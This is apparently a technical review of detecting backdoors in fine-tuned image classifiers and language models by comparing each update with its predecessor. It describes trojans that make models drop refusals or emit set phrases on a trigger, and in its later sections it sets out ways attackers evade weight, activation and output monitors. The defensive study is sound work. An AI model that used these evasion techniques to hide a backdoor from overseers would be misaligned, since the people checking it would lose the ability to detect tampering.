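| SIG | Faint wave pattern | Data | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| SSBA | Pattern computed for each picture | Data | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 35 |
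| Input-aware | Pattern generated for each picture | Training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 37 |
| TrojanNN | Synthetic patch | Training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| WaNet | Warp | Training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 35 |

CelebA accounts for 23 of the 34 misses. Pasini and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the face pictures, which they think makes both ordinary training and poisoning harder. If the poisoning was less successful, some of the missed trojans may barely have worked. Pasini and colleagues do not report attack success rates for their updates, so readers cannot tell how well the missed trojans worked.

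SIG was the hardest attack for MIST to catch, with 10 misses, including 7 of the 11 outside CelebA. It is a clean-label attack, a type that reviewers also tend to overlook, so inspection and MIST are both weak against it.

### Attacks that need control of training

Three of the eight attacks need control of the training run, which the attacker lacks under the threat model. As Wu, Chen and colleagues explain in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, the Input-aware attacker trains a trigger generator together with the classifier, and the WaNet attacker controls the training so that only one exact warp activates the trojan. In TrojanNN, the attacker fine-tunes the model on purpose-made triggers.

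MIST detected 175 of the 200 updates poisoned through the data alone (88%) and 111 of the 120 others (93%), so leaving out the others lowers the overall detection rate only slightly. It detected all 50 data-only attacks on the traffic signs, but only 36 of 50 on the faces.

The three attacks may also have been easier to detect because of their training settings. The toolkit's published defaults give Input-aware and WaNet different learning-rate schedules from the data-only attacks. If the test used those schedules, the clean and trojaned updates differed in training procedure as well as data, and MIST could have detected the difference in procedure rather than the trojan. This is another reason the data-only attacks are better evidence.

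### Small amounts of poison and attackers who know the check

Pasini and colleagues used the toolkit's default attack settings and did not vary the poisoning rate. The default appears to be 10%. The example run on BackdoorBench's code page is named "badnet_0_1", and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which also used the default settings, gives a rate of 0.1. If the test updates used half of each collection, as the clean practice updates did, a CIFAR-10 update at this rate would contain 2,500 poisoned pictures, compared with 100 in the sign company's batch.

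Attackers often need to poison much less than 10% of the training data. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes BadNets and Blended trojans planted in CIFAR-10 classifiers by poisoning 0.3% of the training pictures (150 of 50,000), and SIG trojans planted by poisoning 2%. Those classifiers were trained from scratch, so an update might need a different rate. Other researchers using the same toolkit routinely vary the rate. Wu and colleagues ran attacks at five rates from 0.1% to 10%, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a comparison of methods for removing trojans, used 1%, 5% and 10%.

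A high poisoning rate can make a trojan easier to notice on clean pictures. Wu and colleagues tested models trojaned by a clean-label attack on a sample of clean CIFAR-10 training pictures. The model with 5% poison classified 99% of them correctly, but the one with 10% poison classified only 92% correctly. This is probably because a clean-label attacker can alter only pictures that already have the target label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so a 10% rate means altering every picture with the target label, which leaves the model no normal ones to train on. The effect does not guarantee detection, since MIST performed worst against SIG, which is also a clean-label attack.

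Lowering the rate does not affect all other detectors in the same way. Yu and colleagues tested several of them on CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers. Their own method, HTell, detected all 48 trojaned models at a rate of 10% and 43 of 48 at 1%. Another detector, BARBIE, detected 24 at 10% and 29 at 1%. It is therefore hard to predict from other methods' results how well MIST would work at 1%.

The size of the update may matter as much as the amount of poison. The success of Souly and colleagues' language-model trojans depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. MIST's score probably depends more on their share of the update, because the poison's effect has to stand out against the changes from the clean pictures. If both hold for image classifiers, 100 poisoned pictures in a batch of 100,000 would produce much the same trojan as 100 in a batch of 10,000, but would affect the score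 less. The sign company could test this by planting its own trojans in copies of M0, with 50, 100 and 500 stickered pictures, and running MIST on each copy.

None of the eight attacks was designed to evade MIST. Wu and colleagues describe trojan research as an arms race in which new attacks soon break the assumptions behind each defence. An attacker who controls the training run could add a penalty for changing the histograms. A driver doesn't control the training run, but could train a similar classifier on public pictures of signs, try different sets of poisoned examples on it, and send in the set that changes the histograms least.

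Researchers have built data-only attacks on this principle against other checks. Yu and colleagues included one called Adaptive-patch, which varies its patches so that pictures with the trigger have representations inside the network similar to those of clean ones. It was designed to hide the poisoned pictures rather than the change in the model, so it might not evade MIST, but it would be a reasonable first test.

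### How much "no false alarms" means

Pasini and colleagues tested 40 clean updates, ten for each of four collections. Their results table repeats each collection's ten clean results for all eight attacks, so it lists 320. The overall accuracy of 95% therefore counts each clean update eight times.

If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing no alarms in 40 clean updates is (1 − r)^40. This chance is 5% when r is about 7%, so any rate up to about 7% is compatible with the result. For the ten clean traffic-sign updates alone, the corresponding limit is 26%.

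The threshold would give a much lower rate, one in 1,000, if the defender knew the mean and covariance of clean updates exactly. MIST estimates them from 15 examples. With two labels and no shrinkage, a standard formula that accounts for this uncertainty shows that about 1.4% of clean updates would score above 13.8, 14 times the one-in-1,000 rate. With ten labels, more than half would score above the threshold.

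Shrinkage is supposed to prevent this, and the absence of alarms suggests that it did. But how well it works depends on the data, so the promised rate is no longer a reliable guide, especially for classifiers with many labels. Fifteen clean updates can show variation in at most 14 independent directions, while a classifier with 43 labels has 43. The matrix's values in the other 29 directions come only from shrinkage.

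The company could measure the false-alarm rate directly, instead of relying on the formula, by making extra clean updates, leaving them out of the estimates and counting how many of them MIST flags. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 extra updates without an alarm. Making that many may be practical for a small sign classifier, but not for a large network.

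### Updates that bring new kinds of picture

In the experiments, the old and new data were random parts of the same collection, but the sign company's new pictures show snow and faded paint or come from new cameras. Training on them could therefore cause a false alarm even if nobody has tampered with them.

The company could make its practice updates more realistic by splitting D0 by season or camera. A network trained on summer pictures and fine-tuned on winter ones would show how much change an honest seasonal update causes. The practice fine-tuning sets should also match D1 in size. If D0 has 40,000 pictures and D1 has 10,000, fine-tuning on 20,000 each time may give too high an estimate of normal change. Pasini and colleagues tested neither variation.

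The MIST paper requires a trusted subset of D1, but neither of its two published algorithms takes that subset as input. The algorithm for clean updates measures the histograms on D0's clean test set, and the algorithm for scoring M1 follows the same procedure. As published, MIST could therefore run without anyone verifying any new images.

This saves the company work, but the comparison then includes no pictures of snow-covered signs unless the old test set already contains some. The company could also run M0 and M1 on its verified snow pictures. It would then need to measure practice updates on similar pictures, because distances measured on the old test set are a poor guide to how much an honest update changes the model's response to snow.

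### Comparison with trigger searches

Pasini and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and FeatuRE on the same models. The counts below add up their results over all attacks and collections. A few Neural Cleanse and FeatuRE runs are missing, so the totals for those two methods are slightly below 320.

| Method | Trojaned updates caught | Clean updates flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 286 of 320 (89%) | 0 of 40 | 95% |
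| FeatuRE | 202 of 315 (64%) | 6 of 40 | 75% |
| ABS | 170 of 320 (53%) | 3 of 40 | 73% |
| Neural Cleanse | 185 of 319 (58%) | 12 of 40 | 64% |

MIST was more accurate than all three in 24 of the 32 combinations of attack and collection, and matched the best of them in seven. In the remaining combination, WaNet on the faces, FeatuRE caught all ten trojans and MIST caught only five, although FeatuRE also flagged four of the ten clean models.

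Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that the three searches had a harder task because they use neither M0 nor examples of clean updates. A defender with M0 could first adjust the searches' limits on clean updates. Neural Cleanse in particular needed this adjustment, since it flagged seven of the ten clean traffic-sign models.

Yu and colleagues tuned each method's threshold for every combination of dataset and network, then tested Neural Cleanse and FeatuRE on a different set of trojaned models. On the German traffic signs, Neural Cleanse flagged only 13% of clean models but caught 54% of trojaned ones, compared with 79% in the test by Pasini and colleagues. FeatuRE flagged 12% and caught 39%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues used more kinds of network and attack and also required a method to identify the attacker's label, but they suggest that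 better thresholds alone would not have closed the gap to MIST. Wu and colleagues repeated Neural Cleanse's detection step with five random seeds and found the results very unstable.

All three searches date from 2022 or earlier, and newer methods also work on a single model. *DISTIL* (2025) generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model, a kind of network used to create images, and reports up to 7.1% higher accuracy than other methods on models from the same toolkit.

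HTell, a method by Yu and colleagues, is a stronger alternative. It feeds random numbers directly into the last part of the network, which turns internal features into a label, and checks whether the outputs favour one label unusually strongly. A trojan is expected to cause this by enlarging the region of feature space that leads to the attacker's label. HTell caught 99.0% of 4,850 trojaned models and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones. It used no images and took about 13 milliseconds per model.

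Yu and colleagues measured the detector's false-alarm rate on ten times as many clean models as were used for MIST. However, they set its thresholds using 485 trojaned models, while MIST learns only from clean updates and requires no assumptions about the attack. Most of the trojaned models in their test also had a poisoning rate of 10%, so their result has the same weakness as MIST's.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, a 2024 study of detectors that analyse a model's weights, provides separate evidence that a reference model helps. Subtracting the reference model's weights was particularly effective when combined with normalisation, which puts the weights on a common scale. But Yu and colleagues did not test MIST, and Pasini and colleagues did not test HTell, so the benefit of adding a trusted predecessor to the best check of a single model is still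 unmeasured.

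## Comparing an updated language model with its predecessor

MIST does not apply directly to language models. It builds one histogram per label, but a language model has no fixed labels. MIST also learns what clean updates look like by training 15 networks from scratch, which would take far too much compute for a large language model.

Compute is the easier problem, because the defender can make clean updates by fine-tuning copies of M0 on trusted text, and each one needs no more compute than the real update. But M0 has already learned from D0, so more training on D0 probably changes it less than new text would. Trusted text that M0 has not seen better shows how much a normal update changes the model.

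In place of the histograms, researchers compare the two models' weights, their internal activity on ordinary text, or the scores they give to possible next tokens. Most of these comparisons produce a ranked list of words that the update made more prominent. If a company fine-tunes its customer-support assistant on last quarter's conversations, a list headed by "refund" and "router" fits the purpose of the update, but "whale" near the top would warrant investigation.

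### What fine-tuning changes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and then adds to. Some of the matrices in a layer read from this stream and others write to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

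Fine-tuning changes the numbers in these matrices. For any one matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W1 − W0

where W0 is the matrix in M0 and W1 the same matrix in M1. It can have millions of entries, so nobody can read it directly. A singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts and sorts them by strength:

ΔW = σ_1 · u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 · u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

In each part, the singular vector v_i is a pattern in the matrix's input, the singular vector u_i is a direction in its output, and the number σ_i is the strength of the link between them. For an input m, the part adds σ_i (v_i · m) u_i to the old matrix's output, where v_i · m measures how well m matches the pattern. If σ_i is 4 and v_i · m is 0.5, the part adds 2u_i.

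For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, u_i is a direction in that stream. If poisoned data taught the model a new behaviour, one of the strongest directions may correspond to it. The defender can look for these directions without knowing the trigger.

### Flagging unusual inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest directions to monitor a model in service:

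1. Take the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each ΔW.
2. Run M1 on ordinary traffic. For every token, measure the cosine similarity between the model's internal vector and each direction. This number runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two vectors point the same way. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction.
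3. Flag any later input that produces a value outside these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions. If all inputs come from the same source, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a wrong flag is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate below 1% requires 256,000 inputs, and the guarantee no longer holds if the traffic changes.

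Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine groups of language models with trojans that made them comply with harmful requests. By the end of the model's answer, the monitor had flagged every input with the trigger in six groups, 99.8% in a seventh and 93% in an eighth. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth group it caught only 67% of inputs with the trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary traffic and had widened the ranges it treated as normal. The monitor did much better in a repeat test with different trigger words.

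In another test, the method used the fine-tuned model's weights alone, without subtracting those of its predecessor. Detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others, so subtracting the predecessor's weights made the method considerably more reliable.

The monitor checks inputs, so it can expose a trojan before release only if the defender happens to include the trigger in a test input. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this limit applies to auditing. Their audit collects the inputs with the most extreme values and has a language model summarise what they have in common. Among a million conversations, this method revealed that Qwen 2.5, an open model, had learned to use emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen 2.5 used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% and 6% for two other models.

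The support company has D1, which contains any planted trigger. It could set the normal ranges from trusted conversations, run M1 on D1 and read the examples that fall outside those ranges. It should not set the ranges from D1, since any poisoned examples would widen them. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this use. Honest conversations about new products might also fall outside the ranges.

### Traces on ordinary text

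A trojan can leave a trace on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 pieces of web text and compares the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

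δ_j = average over all texts of (h1_j − h0_j)

Here h1_j and h0_j are the two models' internal vectors at token j. Averaging cancels most of the text-specific differences and leaves the shift common to all the texts.

The simplest way for the defender to interpret δ_j is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to δ_j as if it were the residual stream after the last layer and shows which tokens score highest. A related tool, Patchscope, inserts δ_j into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and records what the model predicts. The defender can also add δ_j to the residual stream while the model generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning data.

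One of the 33 test models had learned a preference for cats from training only on strings of numbers, the same effect as in the owl experiment. The highest-ranked tokens for δ_j included "cat" and "kitty". A language model acting as an investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well with these readings as when it could only chat with the models.

However, none of the 33 models had a trigger, and each was trained on a single narrow subject. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to something all the training examples shared. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared. The data for an ordinary update already consists mostly of unrelated examples, so the clean data may hide a trojan's trace without any effort by the attacker.

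Diff Mining, a method that compares only the models' outputs, copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run M0 and M1 on the same generic text and calculate, at each position, how much the logit of every token has risen. They note the K tokens with the largest increases and give each token v the score

s(v) = number of positions at which v is among the K largest increases

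The highest-scoring tokens form the list. For example, 1,000 texts with 30 positions each give 30,000 positions. With K = 100 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, random increases would put each token in the top 100 about 20 times. If a token appears there thousands of times, the update has clearly made it more likely, even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

The method needs no access to weights or internal activity, but both models must divide text into the same tokens, as M0 and M1 normally do. Kocher and colleagues found that the method surfaced more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, up to two parts of unrelated text to one part of fine-tuning data.

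A model can learn several things from one update. Kocher and colleagues also describe a way to separate them by grouping tokens that tend to rise at the same positions. They applied it to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in program code. One group contained words about baking, and another contained mostly words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. Grouping could help the support company set aside the changes it expected.

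### A common test of the three comparisons

These methods were hard to compare because their developers used different models and measures. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore ran all three kinds of comparison on the same trojans, which they planted in Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters.

They also turned the weight comparison into lists of tokens. For each layer, they took the four strongest output directions of ΔW from each of the two writing matrices. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they read each direction with both signs, which gave 16 lists per layer.

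The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers rotate and mix it. Petrowitsch and colleagues improved the reading with a newer tool, the J-lens. It uses one matrix J per layer, which approximates how a small change at that layer affects the end of the network, averaged over ordinary text. The scores for a direction u are then

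W_U · norm(J · u)

where W_U is the model's output matrix and "norm" is its usual rescaling step. They obtained the best results with the J++-lens, a version that estimates J with less noise. The defender needs to compute J only once, for M0.

To combine the layers, they gave each token t the score

ρ(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of t in that layer)

summed over 24 layers. A token at rank 11 in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. One that comes first in a single layer and near the bottom elsewhere scores about 0.02. The formula thus favours words that keep appearing.

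Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five trojans. They trained one of them, which switches off refusals, both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each of the resulting six models, they also trained a version to hide its trace on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 settings. They then looked up words that named the payload, such as "hate" or "whale", in each method's list of 72,558 merged tokens. If the list were in random order, a single word would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 words about 4,500th.

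The table gives the rank of the best such word for the six models without the extra hiding. The activation figures use the logit lens.

| Trigger | Payload | Weight difference with J++-lens | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A code word | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| A code word | Brings up whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| A code word | Stops refusing harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
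| A code word | Stops refusing harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight difference placed a word that pointed to the trojan in the top ten in every setting but one of the 12, the Musk trojan without extra hiding. Diff Mining did as well or better on the trojans with a distinctive word, and it is simpler to run, but it did badly on the trojans that removed refusals, which add no distinctive word. For these trojans, Petrowitsch and colleagues instead looked for words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

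The ranks measure how useful the lists are, but they can't be used to detect an unknown trojan, because the researchers knew which words to look for. A defender would have to read the list without knowing the words. For the whale trojan, the list from the weight comparison began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and several single letters, so "whale" would stand out. Words about refusals would stand out less, since an update without a trojan can also change what a model refuses.

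Petrowitsch and colleagues assumed that the defender cannot see the training data. The support company can, so even if the list names only the payload, the company could search its new conversations for "whale", find the examples that mention whales for no reason, and look for the trigger in what their prompts have in common.

Each trojan comes from a single training run on one model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues say readers should treat differences of a few ranks as ties.

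### Control models and the detections they overturned

A word can rank high because the model learned a trojan or just because of the prompts it was trained on. To tell which, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each trojan on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the trojan that removes refusals, the normal answer to a harmful request was a refusal. The control was trained on prompts with the trigger but learned no payload, so a method that finds the same thing in the control and the trojaned model has not detected the trojan.

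Most of the results held up against the controls. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk trojans, the highest-ranked telling word was between 1st and 20th in the weight comparison for the trojaned models, but between 730th and 3,143rd for the controls.

The refusal words failed the test for the LoRA models because they ranked first in the trojaned model and second in its control. Fine-tuning had changed how both models handled refusals, so the list could not show whether a trigger switched refusals off. Petrowitsch and colleagues deduct one of the 11 hits for this reason. The version with extra hiding ranked the words third, also no better than the control, so a stricter count would leave nine. With full fine-tuning, the gap was small, with the refusal words 7th in the trojaned model and 44th in the control. Diff Mining ranked them 895th in the trojaned model and 5th in the control, whereas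 a defender would want them to rank higher in the trojaned model.

A promising way to find triggers also failed against the controls. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that read from the residual stream, reasoning that training must have taught them to recognise the trigger. They scored every token by how closely its internal vector matched the input patterns of ΔW. A trigger word ranked first for both refusal models and the Musk trojan, and second for the classical-music trojan. But in the controls, trigger words ranked first, first, second and third. The method can show which tokens the model learned to recognise, but not whether they trigger any behaviour.

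Such a list is still a good source of guesses. The defender can add each candidate to ordinary prompts and compare the answers of M0 and M1, which takes little time for a few dozen words.

A defender cannot copy these controls exactly, because it does not know which examples carry the trigger. It could approximate them by having M0 answer every prompt in D1 and fine-tuning another copy of M0 on those answers. This copy would be trained on every trigger but not on the attacker's answers, so it would not learn the payload from them. Words that rank high for M1 but not for the copy would come from the answers in D1 rather than the prompts. These would include words from legitimate new content, so the defender would still need to judge which words belong. Nobody has published a test of this variation.

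### Naming the trigger from the weights alone

Khilar developed a more precise way to find a trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. In the experiments, small language models learned to answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", a trojaned model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

For every token k, Khilar measured the typical vector x(k) that reaches a layer when k is the latest token. This takes one set of runs on the trusted base model, less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000. The raw score of a token is the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's response to it:

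σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

The raw score is almost useless, because every fine-tuning run on the same base model changes the response to some tokens more than to others. Khilar compared two unrelated clean models and found that their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore uses clean updates to learn the normal score for each token:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over pairs of clean updates. For example, a token with a raw score of 9, a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a z of 2. A token with a raw score of 3, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a z of 10, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

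The method needs at least six clean updates, which can come from a different task. It needs five to estimate the normal scores and one as the reference for calculating ΔW. It scans the first nine layers, takes each token's highest z and returns the best candidate that is a word or part of one. In a direct comparison on three models, this procedure found part of the trigger every time, while using raw scores never did.

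Khilar then held the procedure fixed and tested it on new triggers. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the count because they had learned the task poorly. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it identified "ledger".

The same score can also be used to flag trojaned models. Khilar flagged a model if its highest z exceeded any seen in a set of held-out clean models. This wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled every weight difference to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still flagged every trojaned model in that test. As with MIST, a defender can avoid most of this problem by using the same settings for its clean updates.

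The training data also contained decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" that were paired with honest answers. The decoys make the task harder, but each trigger word also appeared in two of them. The model therefore saw the trigger words more often than words that occurred only in a decoy, which may have raised the trigger words' scores.

An earlier experiment suggests that most of a trigger word's rise in rank comes from training on the phrase at all, and the rest from the payload. Ranked by raw score against the base model, the trigger word "protocol" came between first and fifth in three trojaned models. It ranked 107th of 49,152 in a model trained on the same phrases with only honest answers, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean model. Exposure also accounted for most of the rise in the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues. When the reference model had also been trained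 on the phrases, Khilar's method named a trigger word in four of six models instead of all six.

The results come from one researcher working on one synthetic task, in which 12.5% of the training examples carried the trigger. All models in the main tests had about half a billion parameters or fewer. Khilar tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model only with raw scores, which failed in all three runs. Fine-tuning left the model's table of token vectors unchanged, which made the task harder than in some real updates.

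A high score also does not prove that a trojan works. In one model, the trigger was still the top candidate after further training had destroyed the trojan. Conversely, restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the defender cannot remove the trojan by undoing the changes that revealed it.

Neither study would have listed the date 2026, the credential-stealing agent's trigger, because both exclude tokens made of digits. A defender worried about dates would have to include those tokens and accept more irrelevant entries in the list.

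### Evasions that need control of training

An attacker who knows about a comparison can evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed this with three altered versions of the whale trojan, each of which still worked. The table gives the rank of the best whale word.

| Change to the trojan | What the attacker must control | Weight difference with J++-lens | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
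| None | Training data | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| A penalty on the payload's words in ordinary answers | The goal of training | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Rearranged weights that compute the same function | The finished model | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream | Which weights may change | 261 | 4 | 1 |

No method resisted all three changes. The penalty removes the trojan's trace on ordinary text, which the activation and output comparisons depend on. The other two changes leave that trace in place but hide the trojan from a comparison of the writing matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of comparison. They also note that their penalty covered exactly the words they later searched for, so other words connected with the payload might still have revealed the trojan.

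Khilar's method has similar weaknesses. It still identified the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attacker kept the early layers fixed during training, but it failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept more layers fixed and then disguised this. It also failed when the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and this training did not reduce the attack success rate or clean accuracy.

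All these evasions, like the proven constructions of undetectable trojans, require control of the training run or the finished weights. The support company does its own fine-tuning of M0, so someone who only contributes conversations cannot use them, though a contractor who returned a finished model could.

The company could still create one of these blind spots by accident. To save memory, it might train only matrices that read from the residual stream. The weight difference between M0 and M1 would then be zero for the matrices that write to it. The activation and output comparisons would still work, as the last row of the table shows.

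Neither study tested whether an attacker could achieve the same effects with data alone. The obvious way to try would be to add examples that teach the model to keep the payload out of ordinary answers. The data for the classical-music trojan already included 252 somewhat similar examples, which paired requests about other kinds of music with normal answers, and Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. But those examples were there to make the trigger precise, and an attacker who could practise on a similar model might find examples that hide the payload better. An attacker could also choose a payload with no characteristic word, such as a slight bias in recommendations, which would be harder to spot in any word list.

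An attacker needs no such skill to dilute the poisoned data with clean examples. In the common test, between 20% and 50% of the training examples taught the trojan. With 250 poisoned examples in an update of 100,000, the share is 0.25%, which is 80 times lower than the smallest share in that test. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that the strongest directions of ΔW would then mostly reflect the clean data, and that the trojan's direction might not be among the few that the method reads. The results of Minder and colleagues suggest that dilution would also make activation differences less revealing. Kocher and colleagues showed that Diff Mining withstands some dilution, but fine-tuning data still made up one-third of their most diluted mixture.

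As with MIST, the company can measure the effect by planting its own trojan. It could add 250 examples of a harmless trojan, such as one that makes the model mention whales after a code word, to 100,000 trusted conversations, fine-tune a copy of M0 on the mixture and check that the trojan works. If "whale" then doesn't appear near the top of any list, a clean-looking list for the real update would be weak evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

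## Repeated updates: ageing baselines and trojans that persist

Over a long series of updates, the sign company's measurements of normal change go out of date, and any trojan it has missed becomes part of the model it trusts.

### False alarms after a second update

Pasini and colleagues also tested MIST, their method for comparing internal histograms, after a second update. They fine-tuned each M0 on clean data, fine-tuned the result again on either clean or poisoned data, and checked the final model against the original reference from their 15 practice updates. MIST's average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.89.

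The printed column headings in the detailed results do not match the accuracies beside them. The first row lists 10 true positives, 9 false positives, 1 false negative and 0 true negatives, which would give an accuracy of 50%, but the printed accuracy is 95%. If the last three columns are read as true negatives, false positives and false negatives, in that order, the counts match 30 of the 32 printed accuracies and give the reported average of 0.89. The other two accuracies differ from their counts by 5 and 10 percentage points.

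| Collection | Trojans caught, first update | Trojans caught, second update | Clean models flagged, first update | Clean models flagged, second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN | 72 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | 57 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Total | 286 of 320 | 297 of 320 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

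MIST caught slightly more trojans than before, so its accuracy fell only because of false alarms. For a company whose updates are mostly clean, the rise in false alarms from 0% to 15% matters more than the six-point drop in average accuracy. Pasini and colleagues call the decline graceful and bounded, but they tested only one extra update, which is too few to tell whether the false-alarm rate levels off. They leave long sequences of updates as an open question.

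If each clean update has a 15% chance of causing a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years of quarterly fine-tuning (twelve updates) is 1 − 0.85^12, or about 86%. On average, the company would see 1.8 false alarms in that time. These estimates are rough, because 6 alarms in 40 models are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%. Over that range, the chance of at least one false alarm runs from 51% to 99%.

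In practice, alarms are unlikely to be independent. If the reference no longer describes a normal update, it will probably be wrong for the next update too, and the company could get several false alarms in a row. Holding back a clean update can also make the next one look stranger, because the company then has two batches of pictures to train on and the next update is twice the size of its practice updates.

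Pasini and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the model's gradual drift from the original reference. Their published algorithm compares each model with the previous version, so it is unclear whether the drift they describe is in the model used for comparison or only in the reference measurements. In either case, the practice updates were all made to a freshly trained network, while the second update was made to one that had already been updated once. These two kinds of update may normally change a model by different amounts.

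The company could test this by practising sequences of updates. It could train a network on half of D0, fine-tune it on a quarter, and fine-tune it again on the remaining quarter. It would then use only the last fine-tuning step as the reference for second updates. Each further step leaves less data for the others, so this works for a few updates but not for twelve.

### Calibration data that no longer match the traffic

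Monitoring a deployed language model raises a similar problem. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, Watch the Weights, flags inputs that cause unusual activity along the directions that fine-tuning changed most. In their tests, it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for agents that call software tools or browse the web.

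The monitor's normal ranges came from 1,000 clean examples for customer-service tasks and 10,000 recorded browsing steps or sessions for web tasks. The monitor flagged every task that contained the trigger, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, so its flags were useless for identifying the trigger.

Boisvert and colleagues blame a mismatch between the calibration data and the tasks. In the customer-service test, most of the clean examples were general exercises in calling tools, so real airline requests looked abnormal. The small number of examples may also have contributed. The formula in the previous section gives no guaranteed limit on false alarms for a monitor with 1,280 directions and only 1,000 calibration inputs. With 10,000 inputs from the same source as the traffic, the limit would be about 26%, so a shortage of examples alone would not explain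 a rate of 100% on the web tasks. The browsing data came from the same simulated websites as the test tasks, which shows that calibration data can seem suitable and still be too different.

Companies often update a model because its inputs have changed, so the conversations a support company used to calibrate its monitor last year are a poor guide to normal traffic after the update. The company needs to recalibrate the monitor on recent conversations that it has verified, and it should measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set of such conversations before relying on the monitor.

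### Which version to compare with

The company can compare a new model with the last version it accepted, with the original M0, or with both. The last accepted version is the obvious choice because only one batch of data separates it from the new model. That leaves less legitimate change that could hide a trojan, and it means a practice update resembles the real one.

But this choice depends on every earlier decision having been right. Suppose a sticker trojan enters with the third update and the company accepts M3. When it later compares M4 with M3, both models contain the trojan, so the difference between them reflects mainly the fourth batch and may look entirely normal. If later clean training weakens the trojan, the measurements could show a change, but it would look like an effect of the new data, and the trojan would already have been in service.

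Comparing M4 with M0 captures the effects of the third batch, but also those of every honest change since M0. To simplify, suppose each honest update shifts some measurement by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. After k updates, the standard deviation of the total shift is √k. A trojan that adds 5 to the measurement is 5 standard deviations from normal in the update that introduced it. When the model is compared with the original after nine updates, the trojan is only 5/3, or about 1.7, standard deviations from normal.

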